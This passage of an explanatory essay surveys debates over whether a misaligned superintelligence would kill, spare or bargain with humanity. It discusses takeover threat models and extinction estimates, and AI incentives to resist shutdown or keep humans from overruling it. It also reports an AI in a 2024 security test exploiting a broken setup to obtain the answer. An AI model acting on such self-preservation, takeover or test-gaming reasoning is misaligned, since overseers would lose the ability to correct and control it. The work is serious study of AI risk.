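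The bias he describes, towards having more choices later, agrees with the case of the two doors. The disagreement is over whether staying alive or gaining resources amounts to having more choices. In Turner's model, shutdown is a single state. But a machine that cared about what happened in the world after it was switched off would distinguish many possible futures after shutdown, some much better than others. So the strength of the incentive to survive depends partly on whether the modeller gives the machine preferences about itself or about the world.

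Clark's reply to Gallow does not rely on random goals. If a goal takes time and the machine has to do the work itself, switching the machine off makes success less likely. People who can switch it off are therefore a risk to its goal, almost whatever the goal is. Clark applies this even to an AI that wants people to flourish. It would not kill them, but it could still gain by making sure they never used their formal authority to overrule it, perhaps by making itself indispensable. The argument does not apply to an AI that is unsure whether it has the right goal, because such an AI might welcome correction. Clark also concedes that the argument establishes an incentive but not its size, so it does not predict what an AI would do.

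Thorstad thinks the main question is how strong the incentive to seek power would be. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe because power is useful must show that AIs would want power so much, and care about everything else so little, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He argues that the leading theorems do not show this. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which can seek power without trying to destroy every competitor.

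Thorstad also objects that nobody has ruled out simple remedies. Developers could have an AI estimate how likely people are to judge each possible act a moral catastrophe, and ignore any act for which that likelihood is too high. In an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, a superintelligence takes resources from regions of the universe to which it gives little weight. Thorstad points out that designers could give the human region a large weight, and the machine would then send resources there.

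Thorstad is right that the theorems alone can't establish the conclusion. But developers can give weight to the human region of the actual world only if they know how to make an AI care about it. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he already has other concerns, and whether an AI would have them depends on its training.

### Training may not produce the intended goals

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the claim that training does not do this reliably. In a 2025 interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares explains the claim by saying that modern AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Developers write a process that adjusts a huge network until it gives better answers on their data, but they do not write the network's inner workings and mostly do not understand them. When an AI misbehaves, as several have, developers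 cannot look for a faulty line and change it as they could in an ordinary program.

Soares compares training an AI with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left surviving children, but it gave them drives such as a taste for sugar and fat, not an overriding wish to reproduce. This taste led people to eat well in the ancestral environment, but with modern technology they invented Oreos and birth control. An observer of early humans would have had trouble predicting this.

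Soares uses the same example to explain why a helpful chatbot does not reassure him. Early humans might have cared about reproduction, or about things that happened to lead to reproduction at the time. Either way, they would have had plenty of children, and more as they got smarter, so seeing them do so doesn't favor either theory. In the same way, an AI that wants to help people and an AI that wants something that coincides with helping in training will both look helpful. He thinks the odd failures are more informative, because the two theories make different predictions about them.

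This is a good argument against being reassured by good behaviour, but it does not show that the hidden goals are bad. The comparison with evolution shows that training can produce something other than its target, but it is weaker evidence about how often this will happen with AI. Natural selection worked blindly, whereas developers can notice an unwanted tendency, change the training and test again. Soares would answer that developers can correct only what they can see, and may not see the most dangerous differences from the target until an AI is powerful enough to act on them.

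### Ruthless by default

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more specific case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). He expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to be indifferent to whether anyone lives or dies, and willing to lie and steal whenever that benefits it, unless someone invents a way to prevent this. He admits that this is a strange expectation, since most people are not like that and neither are today's language models.

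Byrnes argues that an AI that could run companies for years or invent new sciences could not be choosing its actions at random, so something has to explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks there are only two plausible explanations. One is imitation, where the AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. He believes language models get nearly all their ability this way, and that they are mostly decent because the people they imitate are. The other is what he calls consequentialism, where the AI searches for whatever actions will bring about a certain result. This includes most reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and learns to repeat what earned a reward.

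A powerful search for results can make a harmless-sounding goal dangerous. If the goal is for a person to be happy, forcibly drugging them may score well. A rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. Byrnes argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so developers who want superintelligence will have to rely on consequentialism, whether they start from language models or from something new.

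Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that humans pursue results well enough to have built a civilisation, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes replied that evolution gave people social instincts, and that nobody yet knows how to build the equivalent into a machine. Another reader doubted that imitation and consequentialism were the only two options. Byrnes gave a weak argument in reply, that he would probably have heard of a third option that could plausibly lead to superintelligence.

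Character training teaches a model to behave like a certain kind of person. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a critic thought it more likely than not that developers could keep AIs decent by continuing this training as the AIs learned new things. Byrnes replied that character training depends on patterns in human writing. If everyone who wrote "I'm going to be honest" then told a lie, training a model to say that it was honest would produce a liar. He argued that these patterns will constrain an AI less as it learns more from its own discoveries, and that a strong enough learner would find ways to fool a fixed judge that developers used to mark its behaviour.

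Byrnes wrote this in February. Since then, AIs developed from language models have proved famous open conjectures, which makes it harder to believe that such systems can't get far beyond what humans know. But developers also use more and more reinforcement learning, so the proofs could have come from either imitation or the search for results. If they came from the search, his argument implies that the models should be getting more ruthless as they improve. He also thinks there is probably a way to build a powerful AI that is not ruthless, and he is trying to find it.

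### How indifference kills

In the short post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a superintelligence completely indifferent to humans would not simply leave them alone.

One reason is that living things contain energy and materials. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. There is vastly more energy elsewhere, but an indifferent AI would use the biosphere as well as the sun, as long as it got more energy out of the biosphere than it spent on collecting it.

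An AI that wanted nothing from people's bodies could also kill them as a side effect, if it ignored what its factories did to them. If it surrounded the sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented that industry growing at full speed would probably ruin the climate well before that, which he finds much more plausible. The waste heat that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is one way this could happen.

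The other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second, which might be a real rival. Soares thinks getting rid of humans would be easier than watching them forever. This seems doubtful for a very powerful AI, since, as another commenter argued, it could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using a tiny fraction of its resources. The motive is stronger for an AI that is still weak and still taking over, and for AIs at war with each other, when a few days' delay could decide who wins. Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover.

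All of these reasons assume that the AI does not care about people at all. Soares thinks that making it care a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. Christiano thinks the central question is whether the AI would care slightly, because keeping humans alive would take so little of a powerful AI's resources that even a very weak preference could be enough for it to do so.

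## The case that it would spare humans: small cares, trade and outside pressure

Christiano's main objection to Soares is that a powerful AI would lose very little by sparing humans. He guesses that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it will eventually have. He thinks most of the loss from sparing humans would come from delay, because keeping Earth livable would slow the AI's industry by something like a month.

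A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. People spend far more than that on goals with no practical return, such as protecting wilderness. Christiano thinks humans would collectively give more than a millionth of their resources to creatures too weak to repay them. He finds it odd to be confident that AIs will care a million times less, since humans are the only minds of this kind anyone has observed.

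A single example is weak evidence, and humans may be kind for reasons that don't apply to machines. Yudkowsky has listed about ten such reasons, including that people use empathy to understand others and that they mostly lived among allies. Christiano replies that a long list of causes suggests kindness is less of a fluke, because other kinds of mind would probably have their own reasons to be kind. AIs learn from the writing of people who value kindness, and being kind to humans works well for them in training.

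Christiano takes one counterargument more seriously. Evolution shaped human kindness before people were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so training could remove its kindness. He answers that this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse in training. This answer is less reassuring if developers come to rely on training that rewards little besides results, as Byrnes expects.

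Christiano gives an AI takeover about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he thinks complete indifference is one of the less likely causes.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt puts numbers on this argument in notes for Redwood Research that he describes as low-effort and very speculative. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, human extinction is about 25% likely and about half of the people then alive will die.

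The biggest danger in his account is industrial growth, which would eventually kill everyone if nothing motivated the AIs to keep people alive. Sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks the AIs would lose well under a billionth of their long-run resources as a result. He gives 85% odds that they would have at least a small motivation to accept that loss, either because they cared a little about people or because someone else rewarded them for sparing people.

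Greenblatt puts the chance that a small motivation to spare humans would still not be enough at about 20%. An impatient AI might count a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs might be in an industrial race, where any that slowed down for humans would lose a large share to the others. Or an AI might never get around to acting on the motivation. Greenblatt remarks that human organisations rarely do well at pursuing tiny aims that take few resources and are unrelated to the rest of their work.

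Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then adjusts this upwards because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would give human survival more than a thousandth of their concern, which would lower the 20% to about 15%, and because some AIs might not want to grow quickly at all. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He estimates that on average it kills about 30% of people.

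The AIs might also want something that amounts to killing people, for example because training left them with strange preferences about humans. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, the takeover itself could be violent. A weak AI would have more reason to kill people, since it could not be sure of winning otherwise. But it might also want to keep some human allies. If industrial growth does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

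The three chances of extinction are 15%, 4% and 5%, which add up to roughly his 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds about 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50% of people.

A simple model gives similar totals. In the model, industrial growth kills everyone if the AIs have no motivation to spare people, and a sixth of people otherwise. Of those who survive this, 6% die because the AIs want to harm people, and the takeover kills 25% of the rest. The table changes one input at a time to show which guesses matter.

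| | Extinction | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greenblatt's inputs | 22% | 50% |
| 50% chance of some motivation to spare people, not 85% | 54% | 71% |
| 15% chance of some motivation to spare people | 86% | 91% |
| A wish to harm people is twice as likely | 26% | 53% |
| The takeover kills half of people, not a quarter | 22% | 67% |
| The takeover kills nobody | 18% | 33% |

The chance that the AIs have any motivation to spare people matters far more than anything else for extinction, but it is also the input with the least support. Greenblatt lists possible sources of motivation but says he ran out of time to discuss them in detail. One reader who accepted his reasoning could not put the chance above 10 to 15%, arguing that making an AI care about people even once it was superintelligent would require alignment work to go very well, in which case there would have been no takeover.

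A more violent takeover would kill many more people but make extinction only slightly more likely. A tiny preference for sparing people would not restrain an AI that was fighting to win. Greenblatt thinks restraint would require sparing people to be one of the AI's main aims.

He also says the answer should not greatly change what anyone does. A takeover would probably make the long-run future much worse, whether it had a 10% or a 90% chance of killing everyone.

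### Seventy-seven dollars

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) disputes a claim resembling Christiano's, that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Suppose an AI surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Seen from the sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky, so leaving a gap for it would reduce the energy the AI collects by that fraction. The same fraction of luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault wouldn't notice losing $77 but still won't send it to you, and Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence likewise won't spare Earth just because the loss would be small.

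Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and that humanity would be asking to keep what it already has rather than asking for a gift. But Yudkowsky means only that being rich doesn't give Arnault a reason to spend money on something he doesn't want. If an AI did want people to live, it wouldn't need a large solar system to support them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone together needs about 800 gigawatts, a few millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

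This refutes the claim about the size of the solar system but not Christiano's argument, which depends on the AI caring slightly. It does raise the question of why the AI would care slightly about humans in particular, when it could spend a billionth of its resources on any of a vast number of things. One commenter imagined people begging a future GPT-100 for Earth. GPT-100 replies that all its predecessors would then want a planet too, and asks what gives humans a better claim.

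Yudkowsky also expects an AI to take all the sunlight instead of stopping at a comfortable amount. He argues that if a company's AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count it as a failure and build another, because companies want AIs that keep trying when a problem is hard. His example is a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a computer that failed to start. The model found a mistake in the test's setup, started a new copy of the target, and had the copy print out the answer.

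### Caring in the wrong way

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, replies to Christiano more directly. They distinguish an AI that has all human values but gives them little weight from an AI that has a few values resembling human ones. They think only the first would reliably set aside a small, pleasant part of the universe for people, and that the second is much easier to create by accident.

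They compare an AI that wanted to preserve humanity to human conservationists, who might, if they could, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. The conservationists would then be preserving an edited version of nature, because they have other wishes besides preserving it. The AI would probably want to change some things about humanity too.

*If Anyone Builds It* imagines an AI that spends a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold everyone to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might decide that nematodes are people and, since they are the most numerous animals, build a paradise for them. Or it might copy human brains into a simulated world and leave them alone, and the first person to master that world could become its permanent dictator. The book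 offers these scenarios as illustrations rather than predictions, and Yudkowsky and Soares mostly expect that an AI would not acquire such a preference at all.

Christiano thinks this exaggerates how precise a caring mind has to be. If people tried to help a weaker species that could talk, and the species said it hated the plan, most people would try a different plan without needing a complete theory of what the species ought to want. Soares answered that he was less worried about a single change that everyone hated than about a long series of changes. People might accept each one and end up in a situation they would never have agreed to.

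Christiano's reply works well against the idea that an AI that cared slightly about people would kill them anyway, because it is very easy to find out that people don't want to die. It works less well against the idea that the AI would slowly distort them. Soares said the exchange had moved him somewhat towards expecting an AI to preserve existing humans and warp them instead of killing them.

### What survival would be worth

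In the best of these outcomes, people keep Earth and run their own affairs. Billions of people would go on living, perhaps longer and better than now. But they would lose control of everything beyond Earth, and for anyone who cares mainly about what humanity could eventually become, that means losing almost everything. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a tragedy for humanity to be stuck in a terrarium when it could have filled the stars. Carl Shulman, who has also written about AI risk, replied to Soares that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die.

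Keeping Earth in good condition is the most resource-intensive way to spare people. An AI that cared only slightly about people might destroy the oceans and the biosphere but keep people in a shelter. It could use even less by scanning human brains and running the copies on computers, which Greenblatt thinks might take only about a trillionth of its resources. He counts this as death unless the person would agree to it on reflection. He also counts it as death if the AI changes someone into an extremely different person without informed consent. So his 50% figure for expected deaths already includes some of the futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

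Some outcomes could be worse than death. One of Christiano's critics asked why an AI with a trillionth of human-like kindness would not also have a trillionth of human-like cruelty, such as a taste for power over others. Christiano thinks training gives AIs little reason to become spiteful. Even if he is right, people who hear only about kindness may mistake a 50% chance of survival for a 50% chance of a good life.

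### Trading with ants

An AI that didn't care about humans might still spare them if they had something to trade. The usual objection is that an AI would have no more reason to trade with humans than humans have to trade with ants. *We Don't Trade with Ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this objection misunderstands why humans don't trade with ants.

Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, mending small cracks and reporting smoke inside walls. Nobody can force them to do it, although people assume that they have no use for ants or could take whatever ants have. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about two kilograms of food a day, so $5 a day in sugar would probably support it comfortably. From how fast ants strip a carcass, she estimates that the colony could move about 70 grams of material a day, which she thinks is more than the crumbs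 on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner, by comparison, costs around $35 an hour.

Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them. People can't tell ants what to do or promise them anything in return, and an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. Even a very simple deal would help both sides. If ants could understand that they would get a plate of honey for leaving the house and be killed for staying, they would leave. AIs can already talk to people, so this obstacle will not prevent trade between AIs and people.

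She also admits that humans may eventually have less to offer AIs than ants have to offer people, because ants can do many things that people can't, while AIs may come to do everything that people can. She even wonders whether AIs would want to trade with ants for longer than with humans. But she doubts that people would become useless as soon as AIs became powerful, and even creatures without useful skills can trade by agreeing to get out of the way.

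### Wages, land and horses

The standard economic argument that the weak can always trade is David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, from the early nineteenth century. It applies even when one side is better at everything. Suppose an AI system and a person can each spend an hour either making designs or doing repairs.

| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI system | 100 | 20 |
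| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI gives up five designs it could have made for each repair it does, while the person gives up only half a design. Suppose they trade at two designs per repair. A person who spends an hour doing two repairs can exchange them for four designs, instead of making one alone. The AI gives four designs for those two repairs, instead of giving up ten to do them itself. Both gain, although the AI is ten times better at repairs and a hundred times better at designs.

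However, the AI will never pay more than five designs for a repair, because at that price it might as well do the repair itself. A person who works ten hours and does 20 repairs therefore earns at most 100 designs a day. Suppose that growing one person's food takes a plot of land that the AI could cover with solar panels and computers that make 1,000 designs a day. The AI would pay up to 1,000 designs a day to rent the plot, so a person who had to rent it would need ten times the highest possible wage just to eat. The law of comparative advantage still holds, since the person earns more by trading than by not trading, but it doesn't guarantee that the person earns enough to live on.

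Yudkowsky illustrates this objection with horses. He points out that people could still send them to glue factories after cars arrived. Horses could still pull carts, but in most jobs their work no longer covered the cost of their hay and stables. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million early in the twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960.

Unlike horses, people can own property, save, sue and vote, and ownership changes the result. A person who owns a plot of land can keep growing food there, whatever the AI would pay for the land. A person with two plots can live on one and rent the other to the AI for up to 1,000 designs a day, far more than anyone could earn by working. People could also buy shares in AI companies before their wages fell.

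The argument from trade depends on the AI respecting human property. At two designs per repair, a day's trade with the person saves the AI 60 designs, while seizing the plot would bring it 1,000. Yudkowsky gives the example of the European conquest of the Americas, where settlers did not always gain more by trading with the inhabitants than by taking their land. Trade therefore protects people only if the AI would lose more than it gained by taking their property.

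### Settling instead of fighting

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argues that AIs with aims of their own would usually do better to reach a settlement with humans than to attack them, because fighting uses up resources and the stronger side might lose.

Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. If they fight, the AI can expect to end up with 72% of what exists now and humans with 8%. Both sides would prefer any peaceful division that gave the AI between 72% and 92% to war.

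If the AI becomes 99.9% sure of winning, and the war would destroy only 0.1% of everything, the same calculation leaves humans with a share between 0.1% and 0.2%. That is about a million times the billionth that Greenblatt thinks the AI would have to give up to spare them. Even a very weak bargaining position might therefore be enough for humans to survive, though not to have much influence over the future.

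The settlement would be hard to maintain. An AI that expects to be far stronger in five years has a reason to sign now and break the agreement later, and people who foresee this have a reason to shut it down while they can. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think the law could help, and propose giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them.

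Without such rights, they argue, humans and misaligned AIs would be in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace. Contracts would let them make many small exchanges. Each side would then lose all future trade if it attacked, and would have a steady record of the other keeping its word.

This argument is most convincing while AIs still need human workers, factories and courts. It gets weaker as AIs become able to replace all of these, which is when people would most need it to hold. AIs might keep property law for dealing with each other, and humans might benefit from it. But one commenter on Yudkowsky's post asked how a society could respect the property of dogs without somebody cheating them out of everything, and suggested that humans might need a regular allowance so that losing everything would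 not be permanent.

Greenblatt does not count a successful settlement as a takeover, so his figures don't cover one. If settlements are likely, the overall danger is lower than his figures for a takeover suggest.

### Someone stronger might be watching

An AI that didn't care about humans or want anything from them might still spare them if it feared something more powerful than itself. Vinge had trouble saying what anyone would gain by following Good's rule about treating inferiors well. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) describes a possible gain.

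He supposes that humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values and goes on to control much of the universe. It could then run very realistic simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. In some of them, a misaligned AI would take over. If that AI prevented other dangerous AIs, and altered itself so that it would leave humans alive and free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harmed the humans, or investigated whether it was in a simulation before committing itself, they would stop it, and it could then expect at most a computer to run on.

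An AI that took over the real Earth would not know whether it was in such a simulation. Suppose it cares only about how many planets it gets. If *q* is the probability that it is in a simulation, sparing humans gains it ten planets with probability *q* and loses it one with probability 1 − *q*. It should spare them if 10*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above 1/11 (about 9%).

Sparing humans may delay the AI's expansion rather than deprive it of a planet. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that every year of delay puts about three more galaxies permanently out of reach, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are also expanding, Matolcsi thinks the loss could be as high as one part in a hundred million. He believes enough people would agree to give up one part in ten million as a reward. That is ten times the loss, so the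 AI's threshold is still about 9%. A higher reward would lower the threshold, and *alignment by default the simulation hypothesis* likewise argues that a low probability could suffice because the AI would lose so little by sparing humans.

Matolcsi himself lists some of the ways this could fail. The AI might not take simulations seriously. It might suspect there are other simulators who want something else. Or it might have goals so horrible that nobody would be willing to give it ten planets.

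In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that anyone alive today can commit a future civilisation to rewarding AIs, since the survivors would have little reason to honour a promise made by frightened ancestors. Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had conquered the universe could run far more simulations of its own to reassure its younger self that killing humans was safe. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources, and that most would go to rewarding the AIs inside them. He thinks people who want to save Earth would outbid an AI that saw it as just another planet.

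Soares had already argued against hopes of this kind. He says a paperclip maximiser would spare people only if it expected more paperclips as a result, and he doubts that anyone could offer it enough. He treats the scheme as a trade between branches of a quantum universe, in which branches where humanity succeeds give up resources on behalf of branches where it fails. If humanity's success required 75 coin flips to all land the right way, successful branches would be about 4 × 10²² times rarer than failed ones. Even by trading everything they owned, they could hardly obtain a single star for the failed branches. Soares meant 75 as the point where the trade stops working, not as an estimate of humanity's chances.

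Matolcsi answered that the branches needn't have split recently. Small accidents determine which people are born, so a history that split off fifty years ago could have different leaders and researchers, and a much better chance of success. Soares agreed about the better chance, but replied that people in such a distant branch would have an enormous number of failed worlds to rescue and no special reason to choose this one.

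They made more progress after Matolcsi proposed a bet. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares reports that while they were working out the terms, he dropped his objection that simulators could not match their simulations closely enough to real AIs. He still thinks the arrangement amounts to aliens buying humanity from the AI that defeated it. Some buyers might honour an agreement to rescue each other, but others would have their own purposes, so he expects anyone who survives this way to find the result weird rather than nice. Yudkowsky also sometimes mentions that an AI might store people and sell them to aliens a billion years later.

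A simpler version involves only reputation. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that an AI might expect to meet other superintelligences, which would be slow to trust it if it had killed the people who made it. Another replied that humans would be like rocks to a superintelligence, unable to negotiate, so killing them would not look like breaking an agreement. This seems hard to settle without knowing what the other superintelligences would be like.

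Simulations and reputation would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. Under Matolcsi's proposal, an AI that killed people would be rewarded with fewer planets, but an AI that might be in the real world could win a whole universe by moving fast. He thinks the AI would probably have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea, but that his proposal would not stop it from bombing the United States if that helped it win.

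## The case that a wiser mind would have better values, whether it keeps or replaces us

An AI that spared humans because it feared a simulator or wanted to trade would not need good values. Some philosophers and AI researchers think a mind that reasoned much better than people would also reason better about ethics, and would treat people well because that is right. Moral convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds would arrive at the same moral values, and that these would be better than ours.

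For greater wisdom to protect anyone, a superintelligence would have to know what is right and also care about it. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expects that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral reasoning, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking. But he adds that its designers would decide what it originally wanted.

### Moral truths that reason could find

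The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave moral convergence its best support, though he was writing about ethics in general. He rejected the common assumption that reason can only tell us how to get what we want. According to Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, he thought people have a reason to avoid future agony whether or not they care about it now, and that they can see this just as they can see that 1 + 1 = 2. He thought they can also have reasons to prevent the agony of others. A review in The New York Review of Books adds that Parfit considered it an objective truth that nobody can deserve to suffer.

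The opposing view is that reasons come from desires. Chappell explains in *Parfit's Ethics* that, on the simplest versions of this view, desires themselves can't be rational or irrational. A paperclip maximiser that ignored human suffering would then be making no mistake. If Parfit was right, it would be missing a fact, and a better reasoner should be less likely to miss it.

The philosopher Peter Singer came to a similar position partly by reading drafts of Parfit's work. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), he describes what was wrong with his earlier view, which he learned from his teacher R. M. Hare. Hare held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to apply it to everyone in the same situation, including himself, but he thought this followed from the meaning of words like "ought". Someone who wanted to keep slaves could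 therefore stop using moral words, and Hare had no argument that this person was irrational.

Singer now thinks reason can find a few very abstract moral truths. He takes three from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick: no moment of a life matters more than another just because of when it comes, what is right for one person is right for anyone else in the same position, and one individual's interests are no more important than another's similar interests.

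These might seem obvious only because of how humans evolved. Singer replies that evolution explains many moral feelings, such as disgust at incest, but not this kind of impartiality, since giving strangers equal weight would have hurt our ancestors' chances of surviving and reproducing. Yet thinkers in many cultures and periods have arrived at something like it. He suggests that people evolved the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and then used it to discover truths with no survival value, such as those of higher mathematics. Rational aliens could find the same truths, and presumably machines could too.

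This explanation is reasonable, but the thinkers could also have converged because of their shared circumstances. All were human, and many lived in large societies that needed rules for dealing with strangers. AI can't easily settle the matter either, since a language model's answers might match Sidgwick's views because its training data included his work.

Singer also expects fairly limited convergence. He doesn't claim that aliens would share his view that only happiness is good in itself, and he thinks that view is just more likely than not to be true. Two superintelligences could accept all three of Sidgwick's truths and still disagree about whether to give people what they want or what would make them happiest.

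### Knowing and not caring

Chalmers traces the disagreement about motivation to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, a fully rational mind can have any values at all, while on Kant's, some values are more rational than others and a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence goes along with rationality, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He also notes that if Kant was right, designers would find it harder to hold a machine to the values they gave it, because it could reject irrational ones.

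The orthogonality thesis, that intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is close to Hume's view. Singer, who believes in moral truths, gives an example of how knowing them might not be enough. He expects that aliens clever enough to reach Earth would see why human interests should count as much as their own similar interests. But some might see the argument, love the taste of human flesh and eat people anyway. He would explain this by saying they aren't purely rational. A follower of Hume would say that their reasoning was fine and they just wanted something else.

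Dung makes the same point about machines in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* He grants that smarter minds are probably better at moral thinking, and cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But he argues that a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers in the world without any motive to follow their advice.

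Some philosophers think this is impossible. Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is, to some degree, motivated to do it. If internalism is true and there are objective moral truths that people can know, then a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

In a 2020 survey, 65% of philosophers specialising in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks believers in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism.

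His main reply is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and doesn't predict how anyone will behave. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to act on it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't sincerely judging that she ought to act that way, perhaps because she doesn't fully grasp what the words mean. If a superintelligence said that killing was wrong while turning people into paperclips, an internalist would conclude that it didn't really mean it, but it would still be killing people.

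A Kantian could answer that such a machine had not fully understood why killing is wrong, and so was not fully rational. This may be true, but a machine that is good at planning can be dangerous without being rational in that sense. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2015) similarly argues that even if all rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values converge, a machine could be extremely good at manipulating its surroundings without being an agent of that kind.

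The philosopher Peter Railton has a more practical argument for convergence. He suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations depend on each other. One of his reasons is that psychopaths have deficits in both. If he is right, developers could not easily build a general intelligence that lacks moral sensitivity, because the lack would damage the rest of its thinking.

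Dung replies that developers can train today's systems to pursue almost any reward extremely well, including a pointless one. Some game-playing AIs, for example, have learned to score by skillfully going round in circles forever. However, he admits that nobody knows whether a system could learn the full range of a superintelligence's abilities from as wide a variety of rewards. The best remaining hope for moral convergence is probably that, in practice, the only training that produces very general intelligence also produces decent motives, which could be true even if Hume was right.

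### Learning what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to reach a hopeful conclusion from premises Bostrom already accepts. He starts from the fact that nobody can write out a complicated goal in full. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, whether paperclips 20 nanometres long count, or whether paperclips count if they will never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper, and everyone who might have used it, into more paperclips. Programmers could settle a few of these questions in advance, but the machine would have to learn the rest for itself.

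Petersen suggests that a machine could learn a final goal by aiming for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and desires until they fit together, without treating any of them as fixed. Otherwise it is hard to see how anyone could learn a final goal, because any standard used to judge the goal would already be the real goal, and without a standard any change would be arbitrary. People seem to revise their goals in something like the way Petersen describes. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, most readers think he has found better goals, not just different ones.

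Petersen admits that coherence alone does not make anyone good. The philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible. So Petersen adds an argument about the self, using an imaginary woman called Hortense who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little money on anaesthetic. But she knows that when Tuesday comes she will care and will cancel in horror, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that an agent has to cooperate with its future selves to be coherent.

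Software can copy and split itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and its descendants. A coherent machine would therefore want its descendants to share its goals. Petersen then applies the same reasoning to the machine's designers. They aimed it at their goals just as it aims its descendants at its own, so it should see its goals as continuous with theirs. It would work out why they wanted paperclips and make useful ones. Since the designers' goals are continuous with other people's in the same way, it would end up looking for goals that fit together with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

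The weakest step in the argument is the one back to the designers' intentions. A machine has a practical reason to agree with its future selves, because they can carry out its plans or wreck them, but it has no such reason to agree with what its designers intended. A woman who becomes a painter may understand exactly why her parents raised her to be a dentist and still not feel that she has misunderstood her own goals.

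Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, since his argument needs several plausible claims to be true at once. His argument also doesn't cover a machine with a goal simple enough to specify in advance, such as making as many objects as possible with an exact alloy, shape and size. He says we would still be in serious trouble if such a goal is enough to produce a superintelligence.

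### What if the right values did not favour humans?

Even a superintelligence that knew what was right and acted on it might not put humans first. Sidgwick's principle of equal interests makes no exception for our species. In *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Singer discusses why he might side with aliens over humans.

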